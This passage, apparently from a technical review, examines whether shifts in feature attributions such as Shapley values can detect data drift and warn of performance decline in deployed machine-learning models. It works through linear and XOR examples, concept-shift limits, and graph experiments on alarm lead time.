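*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Suppose we are explaining a prediction for a 15-year-old, and the licence is the absent feature. The interventional method fills in the licence value from people of all ages, so it also evaluates the model on 15-year-olds with licences, who may not exist. The conditional method fills it in only from other 15-year-olds.

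In any linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). In the model 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, where both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the attributions are therefore 3*x*₁ and *x*₂, which are just rescaled inputs. If the distribution of *x*₁ stays the same, so does the distribution of 3*x*₁, even if *x*₁'s correlation with *x*₂ changes. Taly and Sato warn that testing attributions one at a time will miss a changed correlation in such a model. The change would show in the predictions, whose standard deviation rises from 3.16 to 3.85 when the correlation goes from 0 to 0.8.

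For conditional attributions, Rozenfeld derives a formula that includes the correlation ρ between the features. With coefficients β₁ and β₂, it can be rearranged as

$$\phi_1 = \left(\beta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_2\right)x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_1\,x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \left(\beta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_1\right)x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\beta_2\,x_1$$

At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 4 whether the correlation ρ is 0 or 0.8, but the attributions change from 3 and 1 to 2.2 and 1.8. They are more even when the features are correlated because each feature is then evidence about the other.

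Mougan and colleagues use conditional expectations in their own linear example and recompute them on the new data. They compute the reference attributions assuming no correlation and the live attributions using the live correlation. Some of the paper's intermediate formulas contain small errors, but Rozenfeld's formula supports the conclusion that the attributions change.

Recomputing the attributions avoids the limit described at the start of this section, because they then depend on the whole live data set as well as the individual input. But to calculate them, the operator must estimate the live correlation, and could detect the change directly by comparing that estimate with the reference correlation.

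If the operator instead keeps the relation between the features as it was in the reference data, the result depends on whether the features were correlated there. With a reference correlation of 0.8, the conditional attribution of *x*₁ is 3.4*x*₁ − 1.2*x*₂. Because this attribution depends on both features, its spread changes when their correlation changes. The table shows the standard deviation of the attribution of *x*₁ in the reference data and in the live data.

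| Method | Correlation rises from 0 to 0.8 | Correlation falls from 0.8 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Conditional, fixed on reference data | 3 → 3 | 2.54 → 3.61 |
| Conditional, recomputed on live data | 3 → 2.54 | 2.54 → 3 |

Conditional attributions can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model is 3*x*₁ and the reference correlation is 0.8. Rozenfeld's formula gives *x*₂ an attribution of 1.2*x*₂ and *x*₁ an attribution of 3*x*₁ − 1.2*x*₂. If a fault adds 1 to every value of *x*₂, the average attribution of *x*₂ rises by 1.2 and that of *x*₁ falls by 1.2, while every prediction stays the same. The monitor would then raise the kind of false alarm that attributions were supposed to prevent.

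This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index got an interventional attribution of zero but a substantial conditional attribution, because it is correlated with features the model does use. The conditional attributions of the other features shrank.

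For a linear model, then, an operator who tests one attribution at a time can't detect changes in correlation without also picking up the effects of features the model ignores. Conditional attributions can register changes in correlation but also respond to ignored features, and interventional attributions do neither.

Researchers still disagree about which method is better in general. Rozenfeld argues that the conditional method mistakes correlation for causation and that people should avoid it when features are correlated. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* also finds conditional values misleading when features are highly correlated, and gives the example of a model that returns one of two binary features. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites risk-management researchers who object that interventional values depend on the model's output for unrealistic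 inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both methods, including that the conditional method requires a further model of how the features are related.

Chen and colleagues argue that interventional attributions are better for explaining a model, while conditional attributions are better for using the model to learn about the world. They support this with two experiments. In a loan model, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, which reduced the predicted risk of default much more when they ranked the features by interventional attributions than by conditional ones. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional attributions identified more of those 40 genes than interventional ones did.

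An attribution monitor is meant to show how changes in the data affect a particular model, which is a reason to use interventional attributions. An operator who uses them with a linear model should monitor correlations separately.

Mougan and colleagues compared the two methods using linear models for four prediction tasks on US census data. Their detector's AUC differed by no more than 0.000001 between the two. Both kinds of attribution are weighted sums of the same features, and the detector, also a linear model, can convert one set into the other by reweighting. An operator therefore can't infer from this result how the methods would compare in a monitor that tests each attribution separately.

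### Comparisons with simpler monitors

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with seven other monitors in two main experiments. In one, the outcome was *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, and the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the live data increased from 0 to 1. In the other, they trained a model on US data about white people to predict income, and then added a growing share of people from another racial group. The model did not use race as a feature.

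They scored each monitor by the Pearson correlation between its readings and the true size of the shift. A score of 1 means the readings rise in a straight line as the shift grows. The table gives the results for gradient-boosted trees. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Monitor | Growing correlation | Growing share of a new group |
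|---|---|---|
| Attributions, two-sample classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, two-sample classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Attribution ranking (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Inputs, two-sample classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 |

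The 0.18 for the classifier on inputs is probably due to the type of classifier. It can't be due to missing information, because the inputs contain everything the attributions do. A logistic regression, like the one in the attribution detector, would have an AUC of 0.5 on these inputs, because it relies on a weighted sum of the features, and a change in correlation leaves every such sum symmetrical around zero. A classifier that could multiply the features would detect the shift, and the paper's conceptual comparison lists the classifier on inputs as able to detect it.

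The attributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ give the logistic regression the product it needs, because the model has already learned to multiply the two features. This is useful with hundreds of features, when there are too many combinations to test, because the model's training has picked out some that matter to its predictions.

Attributions can also make a shift easier to detect than predictions do. In this experiment, a correlation of 0.2 raises the average of *x*₁*x*₂ by 0.2 standard deviations. The average prediction rises by only 0.14 standard deviations, because the prediction also includes *x*₃, which makes it more variable. With twenty unrelated terms like *x*₃, the rise would be about 0.04. According to Mougan and colleagues, attributions are more sensitive because they split each prediction into its parts. With only one unrelated term, the benefit was small, 0.99 against 0.97 for the Wasserstein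 distance.

These scores also don't measure how well a monitor detects a shift. A monitor whose AUC rose in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.510 would score 1 but be almost useless, while one whose AUC jumped to its maximum at the smallest shift would score badly. In the paper's plots, the classifier on attributions did respond more strongly to the growing correlation than the classifiers on inputs or predictions. But the comparison doesn't include each monitor's false alarm rate at a given threshold.

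In the experiment with a new racial group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs scored 0.99 and the attribution detector 0.98. Mougan and colleagues write that attributions detect this kind of shift better than the best alternatives, but report that the difference from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not statistically significant. Their better argument is that attributions did well in both experiments, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test failed completely when only the correlation changed. However, the Wasserstein distance between predictions, which doesn't require attributions, scored within 0.03 of the attribution detector in both experiments, including when the income model was a logistic regression.

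Attributions clearly outperformed tests of single features when a correlation changed, and they outperformed NDCG in both experiments. But they were only slightly better than the best monitor of predictions, so the results do not show that attributions are superior in general.

A prediction monitor can't break a shift down by feature. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The detector's AUC was lowest for California and highest for Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the difference. For a model that predicted long commutes, Kansas had the largest shift. The two models used partly different features, which may explain some of the difference between these results.

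A cleaner test used the same data for models of varying complexity. When a new group appeared in the data, attributions barely shifted for decision trees only one or two levels deep but shifted clearly for more complex models. An input monitor would have given the same reading for every model.

None of this shows that attributions can predict a loss of accuracy. In the first version of their paper (2022), Mougan and colleagues concluded that attribution shift could be a better indicator of declining performance than shifts in inputs or predictions. In the 2025 version, they claim only that attribution shift is more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour, and they state that the method can't predict a decline in performance.

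## When does a shift in attributions mean that a model has got worse?

An attribution shift is evidence that the inputs have changed in a way that affects how the model reaches its predictions. Whether more of those predictions are wrong is a separate claim. A model's error rate depends on which inputs it receives and on how often it is wrong about each kind of input. If *e*(*x*) is the share of cases with input *x* that the model gets wrong, then

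$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x)$$

Suppose a credit model misclassifies 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 6.5%. It rises to 11% if their share grows to 40%, and falls to 5% if their share drops to zero. Attributions could shift in both cases, although the model gets worse in one and better in the other.

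The error rates within each group can also change. If a recession raises the error rate for salaried applicants from 5% to 15% while the mix of applicants stays the same, the overall error rate rises to 15.5%. Attributions depend only on the inputs and the model, so they can reflect a change in the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), but not a change in the error rate for a given input, *e*(*x*).

### Why attributions can't reveal a pure concept shift

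With a fixed model and fixed reference data, attributions are a function φ of the input, so if the live inputs keep the reference distribution, then for any set *A* of possible attributions,

$$P(\phi(X_{\text{live}}) \in A) = P(X_{\text{live}} \in \phi^{-1}(A)) = P(X_{\text{ref}} \in \phi^{-1}(A)) = P(\phi(X_{\text{ref}}) \in A)$$

where φ⁻¹(*A*) is the set of inputs whose attributions fall in *A*. The outcome *y* does not appear anywhere, so the attributions keep their distribution whatever happens to the outcomes.

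A monitor is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm during a pure concept shift than in normal service. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of the weeks when the model is failing badly. A larger sample or a better statistical test would not help.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model. In a numerical version of their example, suppose the outcome is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this relation exactly. If the relation then changes to *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, the distributions of the inputs, predictions, attributions and outcomes all stay the same. But the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 8, which is not much better than the 10 it would get by always predicting the average outcome.

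Attributions become useful again if the operator has new labels. Mougan and colleagues changed an outcome from *x*₁²*x*₂ to *x*₁*x*₂² and trained a second model on the new outcomes. The distribution of SHAP values differed between the two models, although the distributions of inputs, predictions and outcomes stayed the same. However, an operator with those labels could also measure the first model's error directly.

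*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) repeats the concept-shift test on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. Injecting a pure concept shift left four label-free indicators, based on the inputs, scores and model confidence, exactly the same in every monitoring window, and attributions would not have changed either.

Concept shifts are common in tabular data, often because the data lack a relevant variable, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). If loan defaults depend on local layoffs and the bank doesn't record them, a wave of layoffs will change the default rate among applicants who look the same in the bank's data. Yet in their review, Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitor concept shift.

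A concept shift can happen alongside a shift in the inputs. If the layoffs also reduce applicants' incomes, that may shift the attributions, and an alarm would then coincide with a real decline in the model's performance. But the size of the attribution shift would reflect the change in incomes, not the change in the default rate.

### Google's XOR example

An attribution monitor can also fail when the relation between inputs and outcomes does not change. Taly and Sato give an example in which the outcome is *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model predicts *x*₁. In the training data *x*₂ is always 0, so the model is always right on that data.

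The table shows two ways the live data could differ, with attributions calculated from an all-zeros baseline. The attribution of *x*₂ is always 0 because the model ignores it.

| Data (equal shares of each input) | Outcomes | Predictions | Attributions of *x*₁ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100% |
| Live: (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0% |
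| Live: (1, 0) only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

When *x*₂ changes from 0 to 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% but the attributions don't shift. They do shift when only (1, 0) remains, although accuracy stays at 100%.

No attribution monitor could detect the collapse in accuracy, but whether a monitor would raise the false alarm depends on its design. With the all-zeros baseline, the global importance of *x*₁ doubles from 0.5 to 1. If the baseline is an average over the reference data, the attribution of *x*₁ is either 0.5 or −0.5. Its average size is then 0.5 in all three rows, so Google's method would find no change. Amazon's NDCG score would also stay at 1, because *x*₁ is always the more important feature. A two-sample classifier would have an AUC of 0.75 with either baseline.

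The collapse is easy to detect from the inputs, unlike a pure concept shift, because *x*₂ goes from always 0 to always 1. It doesn't show up in the attributions because they exclude changes in features the model doesn't use. This prevents false alarms only if those features are also irrelevant to the outcome. For instance, a fraud model trained on payments from a single country can't learn anything from the country field. If the company expands abroad and fraud works differently there, the field's attribution will stay at zero. Taly and Sato therefore recommend monitoring the input features as well.

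### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

Combining monitors doesn't remove the problem, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different levels of accuracy. Suppose a model predicts an illness whenever a patient has a certain symptom. Of 1,000 reference patients, 500 are ill. The symptom occurs in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones, so the model classifies 800 patients correctly.

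Later, only 360 of 1,000 patients have the symptom. One explanation is label shift, in which the illness has become rarer but is as likely to cause the symptom as before. Another is covariate shift, in which the symptom has become rarer but the illness is as common as before both among patients with the symptom and among those without it.

| | Reference | Live, if label shift | Live, if covariate shift |
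|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 600 | 360 | 360 |
| Patients who are ill | 500 | 100 | 350 |
| Correct predictions | 800 | 720 | 830 |

Accuracy falls to 72% under one explanation and rises to 83% under the other. The inputs, predictions and attributions are identical in both.

Suppose an operator knows perfectly both the reference distribution of inputs and outcomes and the live distribution of inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only if further assumptions leave exactly one possibility for the live relation P(*y*|*x*). Any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one assumption about the shift can therefore be wrong under another.

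Mougan and colleagues also cite Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, as evidence that performance is impossible to estimate without assumptions. The theorems are about a related task, learning a good model for new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. They show that this can fail even when the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable and some classifier would do well on both data sets. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that there can still be a more than even chance that the learned classifier is wrong more than half the time. The XOR example is similar, since a model can't learn what happens when *x*₂ is 1 from data in which it is always 0.

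These results rule out a method that works for every shift, but a method can still work well for many that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of reference predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on the reference data. They then estimate live accuracy as the share of live predictions above the same threshold. On image and language data, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though they acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts.

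### Assumptions that restore a link

The first two conditions in this list come from *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022). When both hold, one can calculate live performance from live inputs and labelled reference data. The third is a practical requirement for using this result, and the fourth applies to anyone who reasons from attributions alone.

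1. Stable outcomes: cases with the same input have the same distribution of outcomes as before.
2. Coverage: every kind of live input could also have occurred in the reference data.
3. Known weak spots: the operator has a good estimate of *e*(*x*), the model's error rate on each kind of input.
4. Errors visible in the attributions: among inputs with the same attributions, the model's error rate is the same in live data as in the reference data.

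If the first three assumptions hold, the operator can estimate the live error rate by averaging the reference values of *e*(*x*) over the live inputs, as in the example of the self-employed applicants. The XOR example violates the fourth assumption, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same attributions but the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

The assumption of stable outcomes is the hardest to check, because a direct test needs live labels. For earlier months whose labels have since arrived, an operator can estimate each month's error rate from its inputs alone and compare it with the actual rate. If the two often disagree, the assumption is unsafe, and if they agree, it has held so far but could still fail next month.

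The assumption can also fail because of a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because subscribers are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Attributions would shift in both cases, but in the second, many people with a recorded activity of zero are loyal listeners.

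Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1, using a method that assumes stable outcomes. When behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by only 0.01 on average. When a fault had set activity to zero for half the rows, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that performance hadn't changed. An operator can tell the two cases apart by checking the data pipeline's records to see, for example, whether each subscriber matched a listening record and when each table was last updated.

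The most reliable check is to label a small random sample of live cases, which *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends when a shift is severe. With 400 labels and a true error rate of 11%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 11% from 6.5%. An expert must be able to determine the outcome now, for example by examining a scan, so the check does not work for a loan that may default next year.

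Coverage is easier to check because it concerns only the inputs. The operator can look for categories and ranges in the live data that never occur in the reference data, or train a classifier to distinguish live inputs from reference inputs. If the classifier gives some inputs a probability close to 1 of being live, the reference data contain few or no similar cases, and the operator has no basis for estimating the error rate on those inputs.

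To find a model's weak spots, an operator can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tested this on four data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They created weak spots by removing most of the training examples from certain groups, then gradually put those groups back into the simulated live data. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of their variance, but it still found between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors. Usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

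Their monitor raises an alarm when the share of flagged cases rises, so it targets harmful shifts instead of all shifts. Its guarantee against false alarms also depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged cases are no more common in live data than in the reference data. The method needs labels for the reference period but not for live data.

An operator could use the same approach to check whether errors are visible in the attributions, by training one error model on the inputs and another on the attributions. If the one trained on inputs predicts errors clearly better, some weak spots don't show up in the attributions. But this check can't reveal weak spots that are missing from the reference data. In the XOR example, neither error model would detect a weak spot, because the reference data contain no errors.

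### An alarm as a reason to investigate

Supporters of attribution monitoring consider it useful even if it doesn't predict a loss of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues accept the impossibility results but argue that their method still helps engineers understand how a model interacts with changing data. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report cases in which performance fell while attributions stayed stable. They still keep attributions as one of several monitors, any of which can trigger an audit of the model.

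This is a reasonable defence, because an alarm can be useful evidence even when it isn't proof. Suppose a model gets worse in 5% of weeks, and a monitor raises an alarm in 60% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. After an alarm, the probability that the model has got worse is 24%. About three out of four investigations would find that the model had not got worse, but that may be acceptable if an investigation takes an hour and an undetected failure costs millions.

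An investigation may also find a fault worth fixing, though fixing it won't necessarily improve the model. In Leest and colleagues' streaming example, updating outdated activity data lowered the F1 score because the model then missed more of the subscribers who were about to leave.

The defence justifies acting on alarms, but not assuming that the model is fine when there are none. In the example above, the probability of a decline after a week without an alarm is still 2.3%, and for a pure concept shift, the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the model hasn't declined. The benefit of investigating also depends on when the alarm comes. According to *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), earlier research on attribution monitoring did not examine whether the alarm comes before the model fails, or how long before.

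## Do attributions change before performance falls?

An alarm gives early warning only if it has a positive lead time, meaning it comes before the model's performance falls. Suppose a fraud model starts to fail in week 10 and the bank needs 12 weeks to collect labels, so the failure appears in the accuracy figures in week 22. An alarm in week 7 has a lead time of three weeks and could let the bank prevent all the losses. An alarm in week 14 has a lead time of minus four weeks, which is too late to prevent the first losses but still eight weeks before the failure appears in the accuracy figures.

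Claims about early detection often don't specify whether problems are detected before performance falls or only before labels arrive. Sethi and colleagues (2025) report in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* that their system identifies failing fraud models before labels arrive, which could be true even if every alarm came after the failure began. Basu argues in *Right Predictions, Wrong Reasons*, a talk for practitioners, that a model can keep making correct predictions while its reasoning changes, and that tracking SHAP values helps to catch problems earlier.

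To measure lead time, researchers need the dates of both the alarm and the decline in performance. Most studies record only how much the attributions changed. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) trained a fraud model on three months of transactions and tracked its global feature importance over 21 months. *LAMDA* (2025) compared the 100 most important features of Android malware detectors from month to month. Neither shows whether the attributions changed before or after performance fell. Zafar and colleagues say their framework detects shifts early, but they compare data from before and after a shift, which doesn't measure lead time.

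Szandala and Raczkowski, in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured both dates, using a fixed model and data that changed over time.

### How attributions could change first

Attributions can change before performance does if the model has a fallback. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 1 when a certain pattern is present. The correct answer for a group of cases is 1 throughout, but the first pattern disappears from these cases and later the second does too. With an all-zeros baseline, the Shapley values are:

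| Patterns present | Input | Prediction | Attributions of *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 (correct) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 1 (correct) | 0, 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 (wrong) | 0, 0 |

The attributions change as soon as the first pattern disappears, but the prediction stays correct until the second one does. The lead time is therefore at most the interval between the two losses. If both patterns disappear at once, there is no lead time. A model that returns *x*₁ alone has no fallback, so its prediction fails as soon as its attribution changes.

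A prediction monitor would detect nothing until the model was already wrong. An input monitor, however, could detect the change in *x*₁ as early as an attribution monitor could. If the second pattern never disappears, the model never gets worse and the alarm is false.

### The experiment

Szandala and Raczkowski tested this mechanism on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. In a payment network, for example, the nodes could be transactions and the edges the flow of money between them. Their model is a neural network that sorts graphs into two classes. A second network, the explainer, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much it contributes to the prediction. These weights are attributions but not Shapley values. Both networks stay fixed after training.

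Each artificial graph has 25 nodes. In most positive graphs, two groups of seven nodes, A and B, are both densely connected. In 35% of the positive graphs only B is dense, so learning to recognise B on its own helps the model classify them. The model receives 64 graphs at each of 130 steps. The first 45 steps supply the reference data. When the change is gradual, A loses density roughly between steps 55 and 79, and B between steps 91 and 115.

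To date the harm, they used a conformal predictor, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. It works as follows:

1. Take *n* labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, it is the 90th score.
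3. For each new case, calculate the same score for every possible label, and put the label in the set if its score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.6, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.8 gets the set {fraud}, and one with a probability of 0.55 gets {fraud, legitimate}.

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. As long as new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, coverage averages at least 90%, however good or bad the model is. That guarantee no longer holds when the data shift. Szandala and Raczkowski ran a Page–Hinkley test on the shortfall in coverage to find when the harm began, and another on the attributions to find when the monitor raised its alarm. Calculating coverage requires labels, so they used it only to evaluate the monitor, which needs no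 labels once it is running.

Coverage is a stricter measure than accuracy. In these experiments the median threshold was 0.018, so a set included a label only if the model gave it a probability of at least 98.2%. If the probability of the true label fell from 99% to 97%, the set would no longer contain it, even though it would still be the model's top choice. Coverage can therefore collapse because the model has become slightly less confident, even if its accuracy hasn't fallen.

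### Two corrections for changing graphs

Tracking the weight of each edge over time does not work well when the graphs themselves change, partly because an absent edge has a weight of zero. If an edge has a weight of 0.8 whenever it is present, and it goes from appearing in every graph to appearing in half of them, its average weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the model's use of the edge has not changed. Dividing the average weight by the share of graphs that contain the edge corrects this, since 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

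To test the correction, Szandala and Raczkowski added a decoy group of nodes that eroded on the same schedule as A but carried no information about the label. They then ranked the edges by how much their importance had fallen. With the correction, 62% of the top-ranked edges mattered for the label. Without it, none did, because decoy edges filled all the top places.

The other problem is that an edge may not be identifiable from one graph to the next. "The edge between nodes 3 and 7" can refer to a different edge if the nodes are renumbered, or if each graph is a fresh sample from a large network. When Szandala and Raczkowski renumbered the nodes at random, leaving the data otherwise unchanged, the statistic for individual edges changed by 0.69 on artificial graphs and 0.83 on real ones. They therefore grouped edges by structural role. They assigned each node to one of four classes by its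 number of connections and defined an edge's role as the pair of classes at its ends, which gives ten roles. With this grouping, renumbering had no effect. Tabular data rarely have this problem, because a feature such as income stays in the same column.

The monitor tracks two quantities based on these roles:

- The **mass channel** measures how much of the total weight on the six most important roles has disappeared since the reference period. If the total falls from 10 to 7, the channel reads 0.3.
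- The **distributional channel** measures how the weight has moved between roles. If two roles go from 60% and 40% of the weight to 30% and 70%, the channel reads 0.3, even if the total is the same.

The mass channel divides each role's weight by the number of edges with that role in the reference graphs, not in the current graphs. Dividing by the current number would hide the loss of edges that the monitor is trying to detect, and in one test it cut the lead time from 13 steps to 6.5. But using the reference number brings back part of the first problem, because the channel now falls when edges of an important role disappear, even if the model treats the remaining ones as before. The decoy test doesn't show how serious this is, because it used the statistic for individual edges.

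### Results for gradual and sudden change

Szandala and Raczkowski recorded their predictions for six kinds of change before running the experiments. They added a control in which background edges became more common throughout the graph, a covariate shift that they expected the mass channel to miss. They ran each of the seven 30 times with different random seeds. The table shows median lead times in steps. A negative number means the alarm came after coverage had collapsed.

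| Change | Prediction | Mass channel | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's edges become sparser | Lead | +9 | +14.5 |
| A's nodes disappear | Lead | +13 | +13 |
| A's edges run through new nodes | Lead | −14 | +8.5 |
| A's nodes disappear and irrelevant edges appear | Lead | +8 | +8 |
| A and B collapse together | No lead | −1 | 0 |
| Only irrelevant edges appear (harmless) | No alarm | 0 of 30 runs | 1 of 10 test runs |
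| Background edges become more common | Mass channel misses it | 0 of 30 runs | 29 of 30 runs |

With both channels, the monitor led the coverage test by a median of 8 to 14.5 steps under the four gradual changes but had no lead under the sudden one. The sudden-change result supports the proposed mechanism, because a monitor that was simply faster than the coverage test would have led there too.

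Individual runs varied widely around the medians. The alarm came before the harm in about four out of five gradual runs. In the mixed case, the alarms for the middle half of the runs came anywhere from two steps late to almost 23 steps early.

The mass channel failed when A's edges ran through new nodes, because the new edges had the same structural role as the ones they replaced, so the total weight on that role hardly changed. Szandala and Raczkowski then added the distributional channel, which was not part of the original plan. They chose its threshold on 20 harmless runs and tested it on ten others, where it gave one false alarm. They describe this case as a recovered failure. The lead of 8.5 steps is weaker evidence than the other leads because it comes from a method chosen after the problem was known.

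When background edges became more common, coverage collapsed in all 30 runs. The mass channel missed every collapse, while the distributional channel raised an alarm in 29 runs. It's unclear how much harm the mass channel missed, because some of the collapse in coverage may reflect lower confidence rather than lower accuracy. In an appendix experiment that measured harm by accuracy, Szandala and Raczkowski describe the model as unharmed by covariate shift alone.

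Results were similar on larger graphs. With 50 to 100 nodes, the mass channel's signal came 15.5 to 20.5 steps before performance fell when A's nodes disappeared, but it still came too late when A's edges ran through new nodes.

The lead also depends on the type of attribution. In a separate comparison, the explainer's weights gave a median lead of 24.5 steps, and a gradient-based method gave 22. A counterfactual method, which scores an edge by whether deleting it would change the prediction, was seven steps late and never led in ten runs. Its scores change at about the same time as the predictions, so it cannot give early warning.

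The number of steps is a poor guide to how much warning an operator would get in practice, because a step is one batch of 64 graphs and the experimenters chose how long to wait between eroding A and eroding B. Longer transitions went with longer leads, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 150 runs. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the transition and the lead both end at the collapse. Even if alarms always came at the same step, a later collapse would produce both a longer transition and a longer lead.

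The experiments also don't show how often losing one pattern leads to losing the other. In every run in which A eroded, B eroded too. If A eroded and B survived indefinitely, the same alarm would sound but performance would not fall. An operator would need to know how often that happens before treating the alarm as a forecast.

### Checking for a fallback in advance

The 30 models in the experiment all learned from the same kind of data, but they differed in how accurate they were without A. Szandala and Raczkowski deleted A from the reference graphs and measured each model's accuracy. Eighteen models kept an accuracy of at least 96%, a threshold set in advance, and 12 did not.

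Among the 18 models with a strong fallback, the alarm came before the fall in performance by a median of 29 steps when A's nodes disappeared, 20.5 when its edges became sparser and 14 in the mixed case. Among the other 12, the alarm came a median of 3.5 steps after the fall, and it came early in fewer than half of the runs. This comparison is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the data changed in the same way for both groups and only the models differed.

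An operator of a tabular model could run a similar check before deployment by replacing a group of features with uninformative values and measuring accuracy on labelled data. But the check covers only the features the operator thinks of removing, and they have to guess which ones will fail first.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained gradient-boosted trees for eight tabular supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, when COVID-19 had disrupted the business. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. It tended to fall further when a single feature accounted for more of the model's total importance, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Standard measures of input shift detected a change in all eight tasks but had almost no relation to the size of the fall.

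A model that relies heavily on one feature can still have a fallback. In the task where coverage barely moved, the top feature accounted for 43% of the importance, and Lee suggests that a stable second feature protected the model. The relation was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks. Lee's measure could help an operator decide which models to watch, but it doesn't predict when one of them will fail.

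### Comparison with plain graph statistics

Szandala and Raczkowski also tried a monitor that uses only the graphs, not the model. Its statistic compares how many connections nodes have in the current and reference graphs. They set each monitor's threshold to the lowest value that produced no false alarms on the 30 harmless runs, then pooled the lead times from the 150 runs with gradual or sudden change.

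| Monitor | Median lead, all 150 runs | Alarms when background edges increased |
|---|---|---|
| Individual edge weights, corrected for presence | +10.5 | 0% |
| Number of connections per node | +8 | 100% |
| Both attribution channels | +5 | 93% |
| Mass channel | +3 | 0% |

The plain count of connections gave 8 steps of warning, compared with 3 for the mass channel, and detected the covariate shift in every run. This is unsurprising because attributions contain no information that the inputs lack.

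Attributions give fewer false alarms. At the default threshold, the count of connections raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless runs, and the mass channel in none. An operator could fix this by raising the count's threshold, as in the table's comparison, but would first have to collect examples of harmless change.

Individual edge weights gave the longest lead time, although Szandala and Raczkowski had abandoned them because they fail when nodes lose their identity. The nodes in these artificial graphs kept their numbers, so grouping edges by role discarded useful information. The result is encouraging for tabular data, where features keep their identity, but Szandala and Raczkowski did not test tabular data.

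### Bitcoin transactions

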